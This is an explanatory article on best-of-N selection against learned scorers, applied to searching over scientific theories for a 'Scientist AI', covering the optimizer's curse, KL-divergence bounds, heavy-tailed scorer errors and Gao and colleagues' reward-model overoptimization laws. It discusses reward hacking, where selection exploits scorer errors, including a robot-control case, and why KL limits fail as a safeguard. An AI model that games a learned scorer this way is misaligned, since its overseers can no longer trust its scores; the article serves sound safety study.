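# Best-of-N selection and search over theories against a learned likelihood scorer

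## Sampling many theories and keeping the best-scored one

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a generative AI model without further training. A program samples N answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The answers can be summaries, software patches, robot movements, or competing theories of the same observations. Researchers also call the method rejection sampling or reranking.

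Theories are the relevant case for Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a system without goals of its own that generates explanations of data and estimates how probable they are.

### Generate, score, select

Suppose a laboratory has a table of measurements and no explanation for them. A program gives the measurements to a generator, such as a language model, and samples N theories from it, with some randomness so that the theories differ. These theories form the candidate pool. A scorer, which is also a learned model, takes each theory together with the measurements and outputs one number. The program keeps the theory with the highest number and discards the rest.

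Selection happens entirely in that last step, which loops over the theories and compares their scores. This counts as search outside the network because the weights of both networks (the numbers learned in training) don't change. Red Hat's product documentation, *Chapter 6. Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, lists best-of-N as a standard feature and describes its appeal as better results with the same weights, in exchange for more computing per query. Reinforcement learning against the same scorer would instead change the generator's weights.

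In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want any agency their system needs to sit in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". Code that picks the best-scored of N theories is easy to inspect, but an operator can go from N = 10 to N = 10,000 by editing one integer, and the system then returns quite different theories from the same two networks.

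### What the score should measure

True quality is the quantity that the score estimates. For a summary, it might be how much people like it. For a theory, the natural choice is the posterior, the probability that the theory is right given the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the probability that the theory is right before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is right.

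Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The theory "fair coin" gives that exact sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the theory "this coin lands heads 80% of the time" gives it about 1 in 149, so the likelihood favors the second theory by a factor of 6.9. But most coins are fair. If the fair theory started out 20 times more probable than the other, it is still about 2.9 times more probable after the tosses.

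This is easier in logarithms, because multiplication becomes addition. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is a factor of about 2.72. The fair coin starts 3.0 nats ahead, loses 1.9 on the data and ends 1.1 ahead.

When a prior can't be set by counting, as it can with a box of coins, Bengio and colleagues base it on brevity. The prior halves with each additional bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, a gap of 6.9 nats in log probability that it can close only by fitting the data better.

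Anyone can compute all of this exactly for coins. But when the theory is written in English and the dataset is messy, a learned scorer has to estimate the probability the theory gives to the data, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

### Five theories, one of them overrated

Suppose the generator writes five theories, A to E, in that order. The scorer's errors add up to zero, but its score for one theory is far off. The last column gives the chance that each theory assigns to a positive result in the next experiment. All the numbers are invented.

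| Theory | True log posterior | As a probability | Scorer error | Score | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 14% | −0.3 | −2.3 | 30% |
| B | −1.3 | 27% | +0.1 | −1.2 | 80% |
| C | −0.9 | 41% | −0.5 | −1.4 | 90% |
| D | −2.3 | 10% | +1.5 | −0.8 | 10% |
| E | −3.0 | 5% | −0.8 | −3.8 | 50% |

D has the highest score, which corresponds to a probability of 45%, but its true probability is 10%. C, the best theory in the pool, ranks third.

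With one candidate, the program returns A, whose true log posterior is −2.0. With two, it returns B, at −1.3. The third candidate, C, is the best theory, but the scorer underestimates it, so the program still returns B. Adding D raises the top score from −1.2 to −0.8, but the true log posterior of the returned theory falls to −2.3, which is worse than stopping at A. Researchers call this regime, in which more selection raises scores but lowers true quality, overoptimization. The turning point is the N at which true quality peaks, which is two in this pool.

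One contrived pool can't show how often this happens, and a luckier order of draws would have made the results look better. But in general, when theories are selected by scores that contain errors, the winner tends to be overrated, even if the scorer is unbiased.

### Taking the maximum, sampling, averaging

Best-of-N takes the maximum, but the same five scores permit other uses.

Taking the maximum uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists this as one of the method's advantages. It also means that the size of the winning margin has no effect on the result. D is the only theory kept, even though it beats B by just 0.4 nats, which is well within this scorer's errors.

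A second option is to draw one theory at random, with probability proportional to its score (after converting the scores from logarithms back into probabilities). D is then drawn 40% of the time, B 27%, C 22%, A 9% and E 2%. The theory drawn this way has a true posterior of 22% on average, against 10% for D. A network can also learn to generate theories in these proportions directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest building on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with a frequency proportional to a reward. They liken ordinary maximum-likelihood training to maximizing a reward and the Bayesian approach to matching it. Matching requires finding all the high points of the reward, rather than settling on any one of them.

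Averaging answers a question by weighting every theory's prediction by that theory's score, without selecting a single theory. Weighting by the true posteriors of the five theories gives a 68% probability that the next experiment will come out positive. Weighting by the flawed scores gives 49%, and using D alone gives 10%. Bengio and colleagues want averaging for safety. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one predicts that an action will cause harm, they want the system to report the overall probability of harm rather than pick one explanation arbitrarily.

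Averaging did much better than taking the maximum on the same bad scores, but it still missed by 19 points, and its advantage depends on the error being moderate. If D's error were 5 nats instead of 1.5, which is possible wherever scores are relative and have no ceiling, D would get 96% of the weight and the average would fall to 13%. Also, a scientist choosing which theory to test next cannot test an average.

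In mathematics, where many different solutions end in the same final answer, one can combine best-of-N selection with majority voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) includes this rule as a baseline on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 64 samples, the rule reached 42.4%, compared with 30.6% for a single attempt. A plain majority vote over 64 samples, which uses no scorer, did better, at 44.6%.

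### How hard a given N selects

Choosing the best of five candidates is mild selection compared with choosing the best of 60,000. The usual measure of selection strength is the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it here, we take the ratio of the probability that the selecting system returns an output to the probability that the generator alone returns it, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the selecting system's outputs. The result is zero when selection leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

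For best-of-N the value has a closed form, which Stiennon and colleagues give in an appendix:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

It follows from ranks alone. Order everything the generator could produce from worst score to best, and write each output's position as a number u between 0 and 1. A single draw lands anywhere in that range with equal probability. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, and since the average of log u is −1/N, the formula drops out. (It assumes no ties.)

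The KL divergence is 0.8 nats for best-of-5 and 3.2 for best-of-64. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000, so sixty times the computing adds about 4 nats. The formula has no term for the scorer, so a superb scorer and a terrible one move the output equally far from where it started, and the KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change improved the output.

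### From summaries to robots

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were early users of best-of-N with a learned scorer. They had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model, a network that predicts which summary a person would prefer. They then used best-of-N as a simple but inefficient way to test how far they could optimize against the reward model before the summaries got worse. They went up to N = 2,048 and ran the same test on ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference text. Human approval of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, than approval of those chosen by the reward model. When the team used reinforcement learning to optimize against an earlier reward model, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's ratings were negatively correlated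 with human preferences.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) relied mainly on best-of-N to answer questions. The team trained GPT-3 to look things up in a text-based browser, sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against that reward model. Best-of-64 may have done better partly for reasons specific to browsing, since 64 attempts visit many more websites and the reward model can judge them in hindsight. The team recommended "some amount of rejection sampling, but not too much", but this advice concerned how to divide a computing budget between extra samples and a bigger model, not a turning point.

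The method has since spread beyond text. *CodeMonkeys*, a Stanford system for repairing software, samples ten candidate edits, narrows them to three by running model-written tests, and then chooses among those three in a final selection step. Google's Deep Think mode uses a related method. According to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. Plain best-of-N doesn't change candidates after scoring them.

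*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used a learned scorer to choose among 32 sampled answers to each puzzle in Countdown, where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. On puzzles where the samples included both right and wrong answers, majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the scorer.

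*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the opposite case in robot control. Its models turn camera images and instructions into movements, and a deliberately imperfect scorer chooses among candidate actions. In one obstacle-avoidance task, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised the average predicted reward of the chosen action from 0.182 to 0.202. The action's average reward without the scorer's error fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and the robot completed the task safely in 10 of 50 episodes, down from 16. The sample is small and the drop in reward is tiny, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern matches theory D.

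Drawing more samples can also stop helping. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a scorer that only accepts or rejects, where the program submits a random accepted candidate. Suppose the generator is right 10% of the time, and the scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, it accepts 90 right and 45 wrong, so more samples cannot raise the success rate above two thirds. At small N the false acceptances hardly matter, because they lower the success rate by at most N times the rate at which the scorer accepts wrong answers. A pilot run with a handful of candidates can therefore make a flawed scorer look perfect.

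In the puzzle and robot experiments, researchers could check the scores independently. They could use arithmetic to verify a Countdown answer, and they could compute the robot's reward with the error removed. The operator of a search over theories has no such check and sees only the table's score column, which improves with every increase in N. The question is when a larger search finds better theories and when it finds only higher scores.

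## Theory: how selection picks out the scorer's errors

Smith and Winkler, in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), named the tendency of even an unbiased scorer to overrate the option it scores highest. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the client should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate.

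### The optimizer's curse

The proof takes three lines, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true quality the best. Then:

winner's score − winner's quality
≥ winner's score − best's quality
≥ best's score − best's quality

The first step holds because no candidate has higher quality than the best, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than the winner. Suppose we score the same pool many times, with fresh errors each time. The best candidate stays the same, so if the scorer is unbiased, its error on that candidate, which is the last line, averages zero. The first line is never smaller than the last, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. In the pool of five theories above, the first line is 1.5 (the error for theory D, the winner),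 the second is 0.1, and the third is −0.5 (the error for theory C, the best candidate).

The proof does not depend on the distribution of the errors or on whether different candidates' errors are related. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies a case close to a search over theories, in which several candidates are evaluated on the same sequence of observations. Even if each candidate's total averages zero, the highest total averages at least zero, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

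The size of the curse depends on how many candidates there are and how close they are in true quality. Suppose they are all equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then too high by an average of 0.56 with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced by Ben-Haim). The overestimate shrinks when the candidates differ more. With three candidates whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best one gets the top score 73% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average. The original 2006 paper gave this average as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

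Errors shared by all candidates do less damage. If a scorer overrates every theory of one dataset by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and selection adds no further bias. Errors affect which theory is selected only when they differ between candidates.

Despite the curse, the theory with the top score may still be the best pick available. The problem, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, is that people overestimate the value of their choice. An operator who reads the winner's score as its posterior will be overconfident. A larger search returns worse theories only if the errors have some further property.

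### Half quality, half error

In the simplest model of a search, each candidate's score is its quality plus the scorer's error. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of each other and across candidates. The scores then have variance 2, so the expected top score among N candidates is √2 times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws. Because quality and error have equal variance, each accounts for half of a given score on average.

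| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Both the overestimate and the winner's true quality more than double between N = 10 and N = 1,000. Under these assumptions, a larger search is always worthwhile if samples take little compute, although the score rises twice as much as true quality does. A noisier scorer overestimates by more. With an error variance of 4 instead of 1, quality accounts for a fifth of the score on average, and the best of 1,000 samples has a score of 7.25 and a true quality of 1.45.

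An operator who knew the two variances could correct the winner's score by shrinking it. Halving every score in the table gives the right expected quality for the winner. Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian correction in general, combining each estimate with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. Shrinking preserves the ranking when every candidate has the same prior and the same error variance, but otherwise it can change the winner. For example, a score of 5 with error variance 4 shrinks to 1, while a score of 4 with error variance 1 shrinks to 2. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that it's unclear where those distributions would come from.

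### What the KL divergence can and can't bound

The formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives a selection pressure of 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats for the three pool sizes in the table. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Earlier work had assumed the two were equal.

The difference comes from repeated outputs. In their example, a generator has only two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With enough samples, the program returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, which roughly doubles that output's probability. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N gets, but the formula keeps growing with N.

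The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare, which requires N² times the probability of the generator's most likely output to be far below 1. At N = 1,000, that probability must be well under one in a million. Long English explanations probably meet this condition because a model rarely writes the same page twice, but short equations may not. When they don't, the formula overstates how strongly the program has selected.

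The KL divergence also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), give a short proof for Gaussian quality with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence and t any positive number. A standard inequality bounds the average of t × (gain in quality) after selection by K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × gain) under the generator alone. For a Gaussian, that logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

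average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K).

For N = 10, 100 and 1,000 the ceiling is 1.67, 2.69 and 3.44. A perfect scorer would come close to it, with 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, while the half-error scorer gets 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29. So the KL divergence limits the possible improvement, and the scorer determines how much of it the search collects. (Aouad and colleagues also derive a second ceiling, which depends on how much data trained the scorer.)

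### Large N depends on the top of the ranking

Without Gaussian assumptions, one curve still contains everything needed to predict best-of-N. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at position u in the score ranking, the same u as in the derivation of the KL formula (0 is the worst score, 1 the best). If the scorer is informative everywhere, Q rises from left to right. The average true quality of the winner is then

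V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight N · u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's position, which also gives the KL formula. A candidate at position u wins only if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1) when the draws are independent. The factor N appears because any of the N candidates could be the winner. Gui, Shao and colleagues build their analysis on this identity in *Whether or Where?* (2026) and credit it to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues.

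As N grows, the weights concentrate at the top of the scorer's ranking. The winner comes from the top 1% in about 10% of searches at N = 10, nearly half at N = 64, and almost all at N = 1,000. A scorer's average accuracy mostly depends on how it scores the other 99% of candidates.

Suppose half of a generator's theories are right. With scorer X, the chance that a theory is right rises steadily from 20% at the bottom of the ranking to 80% at the top. Scorer Y ranks theories almost as well, except that everything in its top 1% is wrong. (To keep the total at half, the right theories missing from the top sit evenly among the rest.) Given one right theory and one wrong theory at random, X puts the right one higher 70% of the time and Y does so 68% of the time. Few benchmarks would treat that difference as important. The identity gives these chances that the winner is right:

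| N | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 73% | 68% |
| 64 | 79% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0% |

Scorer Y has its turning point at N = 8.

Gui and colleagues also calculate the effect of adding one more sample. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, in which case the quality changes from Q at the old position to Q at a higher position. The average effect is therefore a weighted sum of the rises and falls in Q, with the most weight near position N/(N + 1). Whether going from 99 candidates to 100 improves average quality depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

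V(N) therefore can't have more turns than Q. If Q never falls, neither does V(N). If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V(N) either does the same or falls from the start. In that case, an operator who could measure V(N) exactly could safely stop at the first N that brought no improvement. But real measurements are noisy, and averaging over easy and hard questions can give Q several peaks even if it has one peak for each question.

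### Why the error tail decides

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on why those scores are high. A theory with an extreme score might be very good, or the scorer might have made a very large error. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a theory is either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), and 10% of the generator's theories are right. A score of 5 then means an error of 4 if the theory is right and 5 if it is wrong. The evidence in favor of "right" is therefore the probability density of an error of 4 on a right theory divided by that of an error of 5 on a wrong one. The table below applies this calculation to several kinds of error. In the first three rows, errors have variance 1 whether or not the theory is right. In the last row, errors on wrong theories have twice the standard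 deviation of errors on right ones.

| Kind of error | Right, if score is 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33% | 58% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Laplace | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 41% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for wrong theories | 18% | 8% | 0.2% | 0% |

If the errors are Gaussian, each additional unit of error is less likely than the one before. A theory that scores 10 is almost certainly right, because an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality is bounded and the error is independent of it, true quality keeps rising with N toward the best the generator can produce.

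The probability of a Laplace error falls exponentially with its size, so each additional unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. A high score is therefore a fixed amount of evidence of quality, and raising it further adds none. As the score increases, expected true quality rises and then levels off above the generator's average.

The Student-t distribution has a heavy tail, so very large errors are rare but much less rare than under an exponential decline. An error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. As N grows, the score therefore stops distinguishing right theories from wrong ones, and the chance that the winner is right falls back toward 10%, the generator's average. If some intermediate N improves on that average, the chance must peak and then fall.

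At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed scorer has the best record in the table, so anyone who tested only modest scores would prefer it to the Gaussian one. But it produces misleading scores after far fewer candidates. On average, about one candidate in 570 scores above 5 with these Student-t errors, compared with about one in 290,000 with Gaussian errors.

The heavier the tail of the errors, the earlier the peak comes. For a generator that is right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate turning points of 5, 11 and 22 to 24 candidates for Student-t errors with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean a heavier tail). Changing the noise scale from 1 to 3 barely moves these peaks. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, they found a decline at every noise level they tried for 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory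 it must eventually fall.

Gaussian errors have a drawback too, because the top score grows only with the square root of log N. With unit variance, raising the top score from 4 to 5 takes roughly 55 times as many samples.

Gui and colleagues suggest finding out which case applies by plotting, for candidates known to be wrong, the logarithm of the fraction that score above each level. A line that keeps getting steeper suggests a Gaussian-like tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a line that flattens out suggests a heavy tail. Average ranking accuracy can't distinguish these cases. But the plot ends at the highest-scoring wrong candidate that someone has labeled, so the shape of the tail beyond that point is still a guess.

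### When bad candidates get the largest errors

The last row of the table shows that Gaussian errors alone don't make a large search safe. Wrong theories in that row have a lower average score than right ones, but their scores spread twice as widely, and at high enough scores the wider spread outweighs the lower average. Almost every theory that scores 5 is wrong. A large search therefore does worse than picking a theory at random, which is right 10% of the time.

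Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If errors are Gaussian and their spread is largest at one particular level of quality, the winner's quality converges to that level as N grows, whether the level is high or low. A scorer that is most erratic on the worst candidates will therefore eventually select one of them.

In the simulations, true quality declined within 512 candidates in four of the six settings where the spread was largest for the worst candidates. In one of those four settings, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

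This failure is plausible in a search over theories. A scorer trained mostly on sensible explanations has little training data on strange ones, so its errors on them may well be larger. Most strange theories are also wrong. Even if the scorer's errors on them average to zero, they can still decide which theory ranks first in a pool of thousands.

### Heavy tails under a KL limit

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to limit the KL divergence from the original model, so that training can't move the outputs far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard fails when the score has a heavy tail. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some change to the model reaches that score while staying within the limit.

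The construction moves a tiny amount of probability onto outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The original model then produces a score above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. If a modified model does so once in a thousand outputs, its average score is higher by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If errors cause those enormous scores, true quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the outputs come from the same distribution as before.

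The proof of the σ√(2K) ceiling works only if the average of e^(t × score) is finite. For a heavy-tailed score, that average is infinite for every positive t, so true quality can have a ceiling at a given KL divergence while the score has none.

Training that maximizes the average score gains more from larger scorer errors, which pushes it toward rare, huge ones. Best-of-N selection isn't pushed this way because it picks the top-scoring candidate regardless of the margin.

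Kwa and colleagues also study a rule much closer to best-of-N, which accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. These results agree with Gui and colleagues' results for Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors, and they don't require quality to be bounded.

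### A rising curve can't vouch for larger pools

Gui and colleagues prove that testing quality up to some pool size cannot show whether it will keep rising at larger ones. For any curve of quality against N measured up to that size, another scorer exists whose curve is as close as one likes over the same range but later returns to the generator's average. If an operator tests N = 10, 100 and 1,000 on questions with known answers and sees quality rise each time, those results therefore don't establish that N = 100,000 will be better still.

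Suppose two scorers rank candidates identically except in the top fraction δ. They can select different candidates only if at least one of the N candidates falls in that fraction, which happens with probability at most N × δ. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, the average quality of their selections therefore differs by at most N × δ. At N = 1,000, a defect in the top millionth of the ranking changes average quality by at most 0.001, which is less than most experiments could detect. At N = 1,000,000, 63% of pools contain at least one candidate from the defective region.

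This is plausible because a scorer's errors can be mixed. A scorer might have Gaussian errors except on one candidate in a million, where something like an odd phrase or a formatting bug triggers a heavy-tailed error. At N = 1,000 it is practically indistinguishable from a purely Gaussian scorer. As N grows without limit, selection with the purely Gaussian scorer would find the best theories available, but selection with this one falls back to the generator's average. Making the heavy-tailed errors half as common doubles the range of N over which they stay hidden, but doesn't make the eventual fall any smaller.

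The size of search that a test can cover grows only in proportion to the amount of labeled data. If a team checks 100,000 candidates and finds no wildly overrated ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search over 100,000 candidates would contain three of them on average. The test is therefore good evidence that a search will contain none only if the search is much smaller than the labeled set and the new questions resemble the old ones.

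### What each result assumes

| Result | Candidates | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner is overrated on average | Any fixed pool | Any | Averages zero for each candidate |
| Score is half quality, half error | Independent draws | Gaussian | Gaussian, same variance as quality, independent of it |
| KL formula is exact | Independent draws, no repeats or ties | Any | Any |
| Gain is at most σ√(2K) | Any selection rule | Gaussian | Any |
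| Quantile identity | Independent draws, no ties | Bounded | Any |
| Gaussian errors improve, Laplace errors plateau, heavy tails return to average | Independent draws | Bounded | Added to quality and independent of it |
| Large N can end below random choice | Independent draws | Bounded | Gaussian, with the widest spread at a low quality level |
| High score at tiny KL divergence | Any generator whose scores have a heavy tail | Any | Need not be independent of quality |
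| A measured rise can later reverse | Independent draws | Bounded | Any |

It is realistic to assume independent draws when a program samples every theory afresh from the same prompt, but not when it shows the generator earlier theories and asks for improvements, because the scorer's errors can then influence later proposals. Quality is bounded if it is measured as the probability that a theory is right. A log posterior is at most zero but has no lower limit, so theorems that assume bounded quality apply to it only if something rules out arbitrarily bad theories.

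Any scorer's error can be treated as additive by defining it as score minus quality. The stronger assumption is that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the scorer to be unbiased at every level of quality. In their counterexample, an unbiased scorer makes Gaussian errors only on candidates with quality between −1 and 1 and scores the rest perfectly. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted candidates settles no higher than 1, even though much better candidates exist.

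Independence probably fails in practice as well. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. Errors that were both light-tailed and independent should have prevented a decline in true quality, but Gao and colleagues had measured one with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large errors tend to occur on worse outputs, though they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

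## Experiments in which one reward model stands in for the truth

Gao and colleagues were able to measure that decline because they replaced human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Using human raters to measure how true quality changes as N rises to tens of thousands of candidates would be very expensive, since the effects are small and every value of N needs many ratings.

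### Labeling with a gold model

The large model is the gold model. A generator writes two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the pair goes into a training set with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred. The researchers train a smaller scorer, often called a proxy, on many such pairs. The generator then writes N answers to a new prompt, the proxy picks one, and the gold model scores it. Repeating this at many values of N gives one curve for the proxy's score and another for the gold score.

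All the models in the study used the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team kept a tenth of them for validation. They shifted the gold scores so that unselected answers averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1.

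Sampling a new pool for every value of N would waste most of the computation, so the team scored one large pool per prompt and averaged over its subsets. They ranked the pool's P answers by proxy score, lowest first. The answer at rank i is selected from a random subset of size N if it is in the subset and the other N − 1 members all rank below it. This has probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(P, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average of the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected gold score of the selected answer. This estimate is very precise when N is much smaller than P, but at N = P there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes a single answer.

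The paper prints the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
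| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, but the gold score goes up and down. The gold curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also rated "pothole" above "sponge", the riddle's standard answer, so the model standing in for the truth is sometimes wrong.

### The law for best-of-N

Averaged over prompts, the gold score rose with N and then fell. The curve that fitted best was

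R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The gain in gold score over the unselected generator is R = α√KL − β·KL, where KL = log N − (N − 1)/N and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The first term grows more and more slowly as KL increases, and the second subtracts β for every nat of KL.

Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, and the curve roughly matched the law's prediction. They had made this prediction in advance, although it only covered an increase in d from 2.43 to 3.16. They couldn't find a satisfactory law for the proxy's own score, which grew almost linearly with d.

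The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d where the maximum occurs.) The KL divergence is d², so the number of candidates at the peak is N ≈ exp(d² + 1), an approximation that works well for N above about 20.

The paper plots α and β but doesn't list their values, so this example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

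| N | KL (nats) | d | Benefit αd | Cost βd² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which is about 147 candidates. The peak is very flat. Completing the square shows that missing it lowers the gold score by β times the squared error in d, so any N from about 70 to about 340 comes within 1% of the best score. Ten candidates already get 83% of the possible gain. An operator who is unsure where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early, at least with a scorer like this one.

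The location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients because the number of candidates grows roughly exponentially with the square of d. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 candidates to about 1,400. Two scorers with similar coefficients can therefore differ tenfold in how many candidates they can safely rank, so a peak measured for one scorer is a poor guide to another's.

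The law can't hold for arbitrarily large d. Under the law, R falls without limit as d grows, but best-of-N always returns something the generator wrote, so if gold scores are bounded, the average gold score can't fall below the score of the generator's worst answer.

### Bigger scorers, more labels, bigger generators

With the generator fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, α and β both changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The penalty coefficient β fell as proxies grew. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the team left them out.

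More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a simple law in the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. The team checked whether these proxies had simply trained for too few steps, and found that adding new comparisons lowered the validation loss much more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 (log 2) of random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

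Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under best-of-N selection, regardless of model size and the amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this at N = 1,000. This would be useful if true, because validation loss is easy to measure, but nothing in the theory of the top of the ranking implies that it holds in general.

The generator's size mattered less. The team compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the better generator didn't make the scorer's errors easier to find. The team tested only two sizes, and neither model was strong enough to write answers that deliberately fool the scorer.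 The results are therefore weak evidence about much more capable generators, and the team warned against extrapolating their laws to them.

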